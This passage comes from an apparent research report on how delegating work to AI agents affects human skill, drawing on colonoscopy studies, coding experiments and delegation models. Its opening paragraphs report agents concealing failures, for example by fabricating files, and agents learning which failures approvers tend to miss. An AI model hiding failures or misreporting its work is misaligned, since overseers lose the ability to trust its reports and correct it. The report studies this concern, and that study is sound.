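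This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer wants correct actions that someone has scrutinised but measures approval instead. The paper also raises the concern that agents could learn which failures people tend to miss. It cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent whose training rewarded undetected failures could become better at hiding them.

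Judging by Anthropic's figures, a user's approval may be weak evidence that a command is safe. Users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use, while testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands, and about 95% after 50 prompts. The two groups are not directly comparable, but if a developer trained an agent only on approvals like these, a dangerous command late in a session would score nearly as high as a routine one.

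Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but present no measurements of it in a deployed agent. Its strength would depend on how much weight developers give to approvals compared with other evidence, such as whether the code works or someone later has to undo the change. Mitchell and colleagues argue that user ratings can suffer from the same problem as approvals, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. This can limit how well users correct the process by giving poor work low ratings. Some developers now use feedback from AI models in place of human ratings, which could reduce the influence of tired users but would also remove some of the human judgement that might have corrected the agent.

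## What delegation does to skill and understanding

People who delegate work can lose a skill, never form it, or become responsible for work they do not understand. Even a skilled developer might accept an agent's fix without knowing how it works. Researchers have found some evidence for each effect, but most of it comes from studies of chatbots and detection tools.

### Losing a skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera, mainly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each examination without a detection tool gives the doctor practice in scanning the whole picture, noticing slight changes in shape or colour, and deciding whether they matter. A doctor who has a tool can start waiting for it to mark a spot instead.

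*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

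The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the tool arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the tool. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The study did not include a similar centre without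 the tool to show how much detection would have changed anyway. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

Most of the fall came from the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Their rates dropped by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points, while those at the other two centres dropped by about 1 and 4. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because a centre will probably have a more ordinary period after an unusually good three months.

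The results from days with the tool are also puzzling, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, more than the 22.4% without it but less than the 28.4% before it was introduced. In the earlier formula, B is 28.4, A is 25.3 and U is 22.4. The skill lost (B − U) is 6 points, and the gain from the tool (A − B) is minus 3.1 points, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors' own searching may have worsened by more than the tool could make up for. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, detection would also have fallen both with and without the tool, and part of the 6 points would not be lost skill.

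A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill among doctors after they stopped using an AI detection tool. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the tool. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

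| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool, and this was the only statistically significant change. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the tool than before getting it.

Both studies may be right, because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors worked without the tool on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect is temporary. If so, the Polish doctors could still find adenomas, but they had got used to leaving part of the search to the tool and searched the same way on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated, focused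 and responsible when working unaided, which also fits this explanation. Patients examined on those days are affected in the same way whether the cause is habit or lost skill.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and a doctor who searches less carefully might miss those first. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which may have hidden some deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after a tool was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal".

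Replying to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025), Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, also concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The evidence makes it plausible that experts search less well on days without a tool they use regularly, but it does not show that they lose the skill permanently.

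### Never forming a skill

Beginners learn much of a skill by making mistakes and finding out why. Suppose a trainee at the online shop thinks the checkout page crashes because of a misspelt discount code. The trainee corrects the spelling, sees the page crash again, and eventually discovers that the database returns nothing for expired codes. After a few such cases, the trainee knows where to look first. If an agent makes the repair, the trainee sees the answer but doesn't practise finding it.

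Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate their programming with and without AI. With AI, they reported breaking problems down less, searching documentation less and discussing technical problems with colleagues less. They also reported less use of a debugger, a program that runs code line by line to help find errors. The amount of code they wrote and fixed, by their own account, differed only slightly. These are impressions from a small survey, but they suggest that AI reduces the investigation involved in programming more than the writing and fixing of code. Beginners probably learn a lot from that investigation.

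Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested how AI assistance affects learning in an experiment that Lenharo describes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). They asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. The difference was especially large on questions about diagnosing errors, a skill they would need to check an agent's code.

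*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a task in which participants used an AI assistant to work with a programming library that was new to them. Those who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the assistant write or debug the code scored far lower. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have already been keener to learn.

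*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants used a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so the extra skipping suggests that they made less effort.

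This gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers kept 185 of the 191 people with the chatbot but only 120 of the 163 without it, so the group without it lost more of its weakest members.

The second experiment fixed this by first testing everyone on three easy problems and excluding people based on the results. It also gave the comparison group a panel of worked solutions, which disappeared at the same point as the chatbot, in case the sudden change was itself disruptive. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% compared with 77%) but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipped problems (10% compared with 7%) was no longer significant. The gaps were larger again in a third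 experiment, on reading comprehension, where participants who had used the chatbot solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others.

In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers.

| Main use of the chatbot | Share of users | Later problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
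| Getting hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| No use | 12% | 89% |
| Comparison group without a chatbot | n/a | 77% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group, which suggests that using a chatbot doesn't necessarily prevent practice. But again, people chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who ignored the chatbot did much better than the comparison group, probably because they were already better at fractions or more motivated. The three groups had similar scores on the easy problems at the start, but those problems may have been too easy to reveal differences in skill.

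Yao summarises an experiment in high school mathematics in which researchers assigned the type of AI help each student received. A standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A version designed to give hints also raised practice grades, and exam grades did not fall. This is stronger evidence that copying answers causes the loss than a comparison of students who chose how to use AI.

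Yao's own study looks for the same difference over years by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she treated solving more problems at the first attempt, with fewer quick retries, as a sign of it. Among ordinary users, those whose practice fitted this pattern one standard deviation more closely gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant difference among users who had qualified for elite contests that forbid AI. In one of those contests, teams whose members had recently shifted towards the pattern tended to score higher, but this result was just short of statistical significance.

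Yao thinks that ordinary users more often let AI replace their practice, while people who qualify for elite contests use it to practise better. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit others. A programmer who plans carefully also solves more problems at the first attempt, so this pattern may reflect AI use in one group and skill in another. The shift towards this pattern did not coincide closely with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant.

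Some beginners may learn better with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with an AI detection tool and three who had learned without one. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations, those trained with the tool found adenomas 35.5% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the others. Those trained with the tool also seemed to spend about a minute longer on each inspection, though many of these times were missing. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

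A tool that detects polyps during a colonoscopy could teach trainees in a way that an agent does not. The trainee still searches the bowel, so when the tool marks a polyp they overlooked, they get feedback on their search. When an agent takes a bug report and returns finished code, a trainee programmer has no attempt of their own to compare with it.

### Not understanding delegated work

Even an experienced programmer can struggle to understand unfamiliar code. The computer scientist Peter Naur described programming as building a theory of the program. Someone who writes a checkout page, for example, learns why the discount comes before the tax, which other pages use the same calculation and what would break if it changed. Much of this never appears in the code, so a developer who accepts an agent's version may not learn it.

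*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses Storey's term "cognitive debt" for the loss of understanding that builds up as people accept such changes. The term resembles "technical debt", programmers' name for shortcuts in code that make later work harder. A newcomer can find technical debt by reading the program, but cognitive debt is a gap in people's understanding, so a team can have a lot of it even if its code is excellent. It slows the team down when something breaks or a customer wants a change, because someone must first work out how the program works.

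Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured this loss with a real coding agent. They asked computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The analysis covers 54 students, each randomly assigned to either the agent or an AI chatbot. The agent edited the students' files directly, and they could accept or reject its changes. The chatbot could not see the students' code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so those using it had to write or adapt most of the program themselves.

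The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately than those with the chatbot. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. Some questions asked which functions the program contained, and others asked what an extract was for or what would happen if it changed. The students with the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the chatbot understood their program better than almost four in five students with the agent.

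The students with the agent did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting the effect of a change, which may be the most useful kind of understanding for someone maintaining a program. Forgetting which functions exist matters less, since a developer can look them up in the file. But these students also did worse at explaining what parts of their program were for, which a reviewer needs to know.

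Balepur and colleagues also tested whether the students could build on their programs. Everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the restricted chatbot. The students who had used the agent did slightly better on average because they started with better programs. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. This second comparison is less reliable because a student who reached the same accuracy with less help may have been a better programmer. The researchers could adjust for that only with a short quiz on web programming.

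The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming produced better first versions than their peers when using the chatbot, but not when using the agent, which gave nearly everyone a good result. In both groups, the more knowledgeable students understood their programs better. An employer who judged the agent group by their finished work would therefore learn little about who could explain or check it.

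How students used the agent may also have mattered. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes by sending the next request. But the seven also knew more about web programming, and both groups were very small, so this does not show that careful review would have helped the others. The seven still scored below the average for students with the chatbot. One student said of using the agent, "I didn't have to think at all." Students with the agent recognised that they understood less but still preferred it.

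The students were working for course credit on a game they would never have to maintain, and they did not know they would be asked questions afterward. A developer who will have to fix the code when it breaks has more reason to read it. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. A better model might explain its work more clearly, but it would also make fewer errors, and investigating errors is one way people come to understand a program.

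### From minutes to years

Only the website experiment compared people with and without an agent. The other studies tested less capable systems, and most of the randomized studies were short.

| Study | System | Use before the unaided test | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | Chatbot | Part of a 10 to 15-minute session | Yes |
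| Shen and Tamkin | AI assistant | One coding task | Yes |
| Balepur and colleagues | Coding agent | Up to 50 minutes | Yes |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Detection tool | About 3 months | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Detection tool | Usually about 100 examinations or more | No |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Detection tool | Training of at least 500 examinations | No |
| Yao | Unknown, AI use inferred | Up to several years | No |

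Short experiments can show that AI help changes what people do next. They are good evidence that someone who copies answers misses practice, since random assignment rules out most other explanations, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be after a year. In the better-controlled fractions experiment, one session reduced the share of problems solved from 77% to 71%. That loss is unlikely to repeat with every session, because people also learn from their work, get used to the tool and notice when they are struggling. If it did repeat, they would be unable to solve any fraction problems after 13 sessions.

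The effect could also fade within the hour. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the chatbot and do not know whether the difference would have lasted until the next day. They suggest that it could instead grow, because someone who gets answers in seconds may come to feel that working alone is unusually slow, delegate more, and then find unaided work slower still. The higher rate of skipped problems in two of the experiments is consistent with this, but testing it would take many sessions with the same people.

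Longer studies follow people for months or years but have trouble isolating the effect of AI. Long use of a tool can erode skills. Lenharo reports that accountants who had relied on conventional software for over a decade forgot how to do several routine tasks. None of the studies here measured people's unaided skill before and after months of using agents. Agents may do more harm than chatbots because they leave people less of the work to practise on, though they may do less harm to some skills if people use the time saved to practise them.

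### Work beyond people's own skill

Many developers say AI has given them new abilities. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they could not do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them. One developer said they could now take on "org-scale problems that would have been out of reach solo".

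The researchers invited 4,000 developers, and those with something to report were probably more likely to answer. The question also prompted people to name a gain. Developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

Even if all the answers were accurate, they would show only what people can do with AI. Suppose a developer who has never built a mobile app produces one with an agent. This raises A in the formula, but it raises U only if the developer could now build part of an app alone. A developer can therefore gain a great deal from an agent while becoming more dependent on it.

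Some people do learn lasting skills from AI. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant was down, still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them scored either well or poorly than in the comparison group. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some junior lawyers and replaced it for others. A company that sees no change in its trainees' average score might therefore still have several who are falling behind.

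Choudhuri and colleagues draw a similar distinction between developers whose judgement improves as the AI becomes more capable and "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. Some of the developers they surveyed described learning new skills from AI and writing down their own standards to guide it. The study did not test these developers, so it doesn't show how many had learned enough to check the work they were now taking on.

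### Which skills can safely lapse

Some skills are not worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who practise a task less because a tool does it reliably can give more attention to other tasks. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilots. A doctor using a detection tool, for example, might spend less effort watching for polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is unavailable, working badly or giving misleading results.

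The Polish study did not measure whether doctors improved at anything else, so it cannot show that reallocation took place. Better exposure of the bowel should help doctors find adenomas with or without a tool, yet unaided detection fell. Their argument still helps identify which losses matter. A developer can probably forget a command's exact wording, since looking it up takes seconds. Forgetting how to trace a fault is more serious if the same developer has to approve an agent's repairs, because the developer needs that skill whenever the agent is wrong.

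Some skills also matter because others build on them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that an adult can leave fractions to a calculator, but a child who never learns them will struggle with algebra. Programming may work the same way. A senior developer who stops writing routine code already knows what faults in it look like, and may lose little. A trainee might learn to judge larger designs by fixing that code. If an employer lets both of them delegate it, the employer may find years later that nobody has learned to check the agent's harder work.

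## Why dependence can be hard to undo

A worker who has lost a skill could stop using the agent and practise again, but the loss makes stopping less attractive. Delegation reduces practice, less practice lowers skill, and lower skill makes the agent the better choice for the next task. Mathematical models of this loop predict that people can stay dependent on a tool under conditions that would not have made them dependent in the first place, though the evidence for this is still indirect.

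### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a worker's skill, s, and an agent's quality are both rated from 0 to 1. Each month, the worker delegates the job if the agent's quality is higher than s, and otherwise does it by hand. Skill falls by 5% in a month when the agent does the work. In a month when the worker does it, skill rises by a tenth of the gap between s and 1.

A worker with a skill of 0.8 delegates to an agent with a quality of 0.9. The worker's skill falls by 5% a month, so after a year it is 0.8 × 0.95¹² ≈ 0.43. The agent's quality then drops to 0.7, perhaps because the company has switched to a cheaper model. With a skill of 0.8, the worker would have done the job by hand, but at 0.43 they keep delegating and their skill keeps falling.

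This is hysteresis, meaning the outcome depends on past conditions as well as present ones. The agent had to be better than 0.8 to take over the job, but the worker will now take the job back only if the agent falls below 0.43. The worker's skill drops below 0.7 only in the third month, so if the agent had got worse after two months, the worker would have returned to manual work and recovered their skill.

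The worker could also choose to go back to doing the work themselves. They would need just over six months of practice to raise their skill from 0.43 to 0.7, and the agent would do better work than they did throughout that time. An employer who compared only each month's results would end the attempt early.

### Delegation that follows performance

The worker in this example hands over everything or nothing. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let delegation change gradually. Their model follows a person who does many similar tasks and delegates a share p of them to an AI with a fixed skill q. The person's own skill s and the share p change together:

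rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d·p·s]

rate of change of p = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − q)²]

In the first rule, people learn from the tasks they do themselves, and learn more when their errors are still large. They forget when they delegate tasks, at a rate set by d. In the second rule, people compare their squared error with the AI's and delegate more when the AI's is smaller, adjusting at a speed set by the constant k. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1.

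With the paper's default values, q = 0.5 and d = 2, a person who is exactly as skilled as the AI loses skill if they delegate 40% of tasks, because practice contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the first bracket and forgetting takes away 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. The AI is then better than they are, so they delegate more and their skill falls faster, until they have no skill and delegate everything. If they start by delegating 30%, practice contributes 0.35 and forgetting takes away 0.30. Their skill rises above the AI's and they delegate less, until they are fully skilled and delegate nothing. At this starting level of skill, the dividing line between the two outcomes is delegating one third of tasks.

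Dependence becomes hard to undo at a lower share of delegated work for people with less skill. It can become hard to undo even for someone who is better than the AI if they start out delegating nearly everything, because their skill may drop below the AI's before they cut back.

The two outcomes appear only because people adjust how much they delegate. If the share they delegated were fixed, everyone would settle at the same skill level wherever they began. Someone who always delegated a fifth of their tasks would end at a skill level of two thirds. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also derives lower long-run skill when workers can replace their own effort with AI help. Forgetting can therefore do harm even without hysteresis, when people's final skill doesn't depend on where they started.

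When an AI is better, more people end up dependent on it, and the harm takes longer to show. People who are less skilled than the AI may do better work with it at first, but Huang and Vishnoi prove that they eventually do worse than if they had never had it. The proof assumes that anyone who practises alone approaches perfect performance and so overtakes the AI. If an AI does a task better than any person could learn to, delegating the task keeps producing better work, and the lost skill matters only when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

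### Availability and sudden collapse

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, asks what happens as a tool becomes easier to reach. His model adds availability a, which runs from 0 (never available) to 1 (always). Here s is how well a person does once the tool is gone, and p is the chance that they pass any given step to it:

rate of change of s = r(1 − p)(c − s) − m·p·s

rate of change of p = b·a·T(s)(1 − p) − [g(1 − a) + e]·p

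Skill grows towards a ceiling c as people do steps themselves and decays as they hand steps to the tool. The temptation to use the tool, T(s), is near 0 when skill is well above 0.5 and near 1 when skill is well below it. Reliance grows when the tool is available and tempting. It shrinks when the tool is unavailable, and also because people have a small tendency to stop using it anyway. The letters r, m, b, g and e are constants.

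With Krakauer's baseline values, if availability rises slowly for a skilled user, skill stays at roughly 0.9 or more until availability reaches about 0.87, then collapses to about 0.07. It recovers only when availability falls below about 0.38. Between those thresholds, two people with the same tool can keep very different skill levels. At an availability of 0.6, one can have a skill of 0.99 and the other 0.19.

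Which state people reach depends on what they learned before they got the tool. An untrained person becomes dependent once the tool's availability passes about 0.38, while a well-trained person does so only above about 0.87. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents. If a senior developer and a trainee at the online shop received the same agent on the same day, the trainee could become dependent on it while the senior developer did not.

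Krakauer calls the ceiling c the tool's transparency, meaning the share of its workings that a user can reconstruct in their head. A map has a high ceiling and satellite navigation a low one, which he sets at 0.25 for illustration. In his model, even experts lose their skill if the ceiling is low enough. But the equation also applies this ceiling to the steps people do themselves, so the skill of an expert driver who had satellite navigation and ignored it would still fall towards 0.25. This is implausible because drivers also learn from the roads. Krakauer restricts the model to people who always work with tools, but they too can learn from the work itself.

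### When the person stops setting goals

Krakauer also divides work into memory (holding information), operations (using it) and policy (choosing the next step and the goal), and whoever sets the policy is in charge.

Suppose the shop's developer knows that customers abandon the checkout page but not why. The right goal might be a faster page, clearer prices or a way to buy without an account. In Krakauer's model, the policy passes to the tool when the goal is uncertain, the tool is at least as good as the person at memory and operations, and it is better at working out the goal and choosing steps. The work then takes less time on average if the tool decides, so a developer who only wants the quickest result will let it decide and then mainly carry out or approve its choices.

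To take the role back, Krakauer argues, the person would have to learn the tool's own model of goals and methods. The skill they could reach shrinks as that model grows:

highest attainable skill = c ÷ (1 + size of the tool's model ÷ amount a person can learn)

Krakauer gives illustrative figures for a language model whose answers people accept uncritically: a ceiling of 0.9, a size of 500 million units and a learning budget of 1,000. These produce a result of about 0.000002. Learning the model would take far more effort than it could be worth, so the person leaves the decisions to the tool. Krakauer says the role "cannot be taken back", although he also describes the change as "difficult to reverse".

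The argument supports only the weaker wording. It depends on the assumption that whoever can finish fastest gets to choose the goal, but people can accept slower work to decide for themselves. They can also overrule a tool without matching its knowledge. For example, a client can reject an architect's plan and ask for a smaller house without knowing how to design one.

In the model, the goal also already exists and has to be found. This fits a developer trying to discover why customers leave, but not one deciding whether the shop should pressure them to stay, which is a choice about what to value. A person could leave the search to an agent and still make this choice themselves. They are more at risk of losing it if they no longer understand the alternatives, because they then have little basis for rejecting what the agent proposes.

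### Which assumptions make the loss last

In both models, people who lose access to the tool recover their skill, at least up to the ceiling. Huang and Vishnoi's equations give full recovery from any level above zero. People stay dependent because the tool is still available and they keep choosing to use it.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model a loss of skill that is closer to truly irreversible. They assume that people need some skill to gain more, so learning almost stops when skill is near zero. Recovery time then depends heavily on how well people can relearn from scratch, ranging from 28 units of time under the most favourable assumption to 78 under the least favourable. This assumption that learning almost stops seems too pessimistic for individuals, since complete beginners learn to program every year. It is more plausible for a whole profession that has no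 teachers left. Learning is also slow near zero in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but they describe this as a modelling choice, not an empirical claim.

Skill can also stay low when it would be easy to regain. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who knows that AI use erodes skill and adopts it anyway because the gains come first. In one case their equations allow, a worker uses AI for an eighth of the work. Output immediately rises by 11%, then declines as skill fades and settles about 2% below where it started. Giving up the AI would eventually restore the old level, but first cut output by another 11%. A manager who cares mostly about short-term output has even less reason to stop using it.

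| Model | Learning at very low skill | After the tool is removed | Why people keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | Very slow | Full recovery from any level above zero | It outperforms them |
| Park and colleagues | Very slow | Slow recovery | It outperforms them, and others use it |
| Krakauer | Fastest | Recovery up to the ceiling | Low skill makes it tempting |
| Caosun and Aral | Fastest | Full recovery | Stopping lowers output at first |

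All four describe a skill with a single number, so an expert who has declined to 0.43 improves no faster than a newcomer at 0.43. This probably exaggerates how hard it is for experts to recover. Krakauer cites a theory of memory by Bjork and Bjork that distinguishes how well a person has stored something from how easily they can retrieve it. If disuse mainly weakens retrieval, a lapsed developer should relearn how to trace faults faster than they first learned it. The Norwegian doctors did no worse after losing their detection tool than before they got it, which fits this idea, but they may never have lost any skill. A direct test would compare how long experts take to relearn a skill they had delegated with how long beginners take to learn it.

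*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers lost skill the simplest harm to treat in principle, because a hospital can restore the practice that AI displaced. Trainees who never acquired the skill have no earlier ability to recover, so hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause is removed, is a more serious worry for them than for their senior colleagues.

People may also learn from the AI's work. When Huang and Vishnoi add this to their model, the dependent state remains, but skill in that state no longer falls to zero. If people learn from the AI as strongly as they forget, their skill settles at half the AI's. The loop also weakens when the AI's results depend on the user's own ability, because a less skilled person then gains less by delegating.

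### What deliberate practice changes

Regular practice limits how far skill can fall, but the models imply that people need a lot of it. To keep their skill at 0.8, a person could delegate at most 11% of tasks in Huang and Vishnoi's model, 17% in Krakauer's and 20% in Caosun and Aral's. Where the result depends on the model's settings, these figures use the default values. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people must do some tasks without AI. With a highly capable AI, average skill settled at 0.16 without the rule, 0.31 when people did a fifth of tasks alone and 0.53 when they did two fifths. The paper correctly reports that the one-fifth rule preserves 92% more capability than no rule, but people still ended up with less than a third of full skill.

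These figures may be too pessimistic, because the models treat every task as equally good practice. A developer who traces one difficult fault a week may keep more skill than one who writes a fifth of the routine code by hand. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) partly accounts for what people practise on. In its model, workers learn most when the AI succeeds about half the time, because they need both useful output to study and failures to handle themselves.

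If there is hysteresis, a temporary period of required practice can have a lasting effect. The worker in the invented example needs to practise only until they are better than the agent, and will then choose manual work without being required to. If there is no hysteresis, the benefit fades once the requirement ends. An employer deciding between a training course and a permanent practice requirement would need to know whether hysteresis exists.

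### What the evidence supports so far

Experiments support parts of the loop. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who lost access to their chatbot did worse and gave up more often than those who had never used one. Krakauer cites research in which people who used the internet to answer some questions became more likely to use it for the next ones.

The complete loop has weaker support. Krakauer acknowledges that three of his predictions have only correlational support:

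- **Two stable states:** People with the same access can settle at either high or low skill. His main example is pilots who seldom fly by hand, lose confidence and so prefer the automation.
- **Divergence:** As people rely more on a tool, they do better with it and worse without it.
- **Capacity wall:** When a task is too large for someone to have learned more than part of it from the tool, they do worse after losing the tool than they originally did unaided.

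He rates the evidence about prior learning as strong, but it comes from comparing groups such as pilots, drivers and abacus experts, whose tools and skills differ in many other ways.

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes Subramanya and colleagues' survey of office and other knowledge workers at two points in time. Heavier AI use was associated with greater dependence, which was associated with a feeling of having lost skill. The survey did not test skill, and people who already felt less capable may have turned to AI more.

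Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold. Even the rates are uncertain. They estimated the rate for medicine from the fall in detection at the four Polish colonoscopy centres, but that fall may have had other causes. A single before-and-after difference also can't distinguish their model from a simpler model of forgetting.

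Research on calculators gives some reason to doubt that the loop is inevitable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. But teachers usually decide what students practise, while a worker with an agent may practise very little. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". Their model can produce a smooth decline, a sudden loss or repeated cycles, depending on the values they choose.

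### Raising access and then lowering it

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the loop. In this experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional help for some of them, then alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object and cost a small part of the person's bonus. The researchers varied this cost at random. People asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it cost more.

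Participants got faster at placing objects correctly in all three conditions. The average gain was 1.95 objects per minute without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This ordering fits the loop, but the evidence that cheap help reduced learning was weak (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test). The study lasted about an hour and used a simple hint tool. It also removed the help completely, so it could not show whether people who had become reliant would have stayed reliant if their access had only been reduced.

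To test for hysteresis, Krakauer proposes raising and then lowering the same people's access to a tool. A company could raise the share of tasks on which developers may use an agent from none to all in steps of a fifth, then lower it through the same steps. At each step, the developers would choose how much of the permitted help to use, because the loop depends on that choice. Huang and Vishnoi suggest measuring skill with randomly selected tasks that people must do without AI. If developers chose these tasks themselves, they might pick easy ones and appear more skilled than they were.

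Without hysteresis, developers who could use the agent for three fifths of their tasks would eventually have the same skill whether their access was being increased or reduced. Lower skill while access was being reduced would support the models, but slow recovery could produce the same result. Someone who needs six months to relearn a skill will still perform worse after one month, even if they later recover completely. Researchers would therefore have to hold each level of access until skill stopped changing. They could also repeat the experiment with longer periods at each level, which would shrink a gap caused by slow recovery but not one caused by hysteresis. Everyone would need to keep the same version of the agent, and a comparison group with constant access would show changes that had other causes.

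Such an experiment could take years. Krakauer's analysis of a review of 53 studies suggests that unused cognitive skills take about 48 days to reach half of their eventual loss, so each step would have to last several months. A shorter version could randomly give one group heavy access and another little, then move both to the same intermediate level. If their skills converged, reducing access would be enough to undo dependence at that level. If their skills still differed long after the change, skill would depend on past access as well as current access, as the models predict.

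## What happens when organisations build work around agents and then lose them

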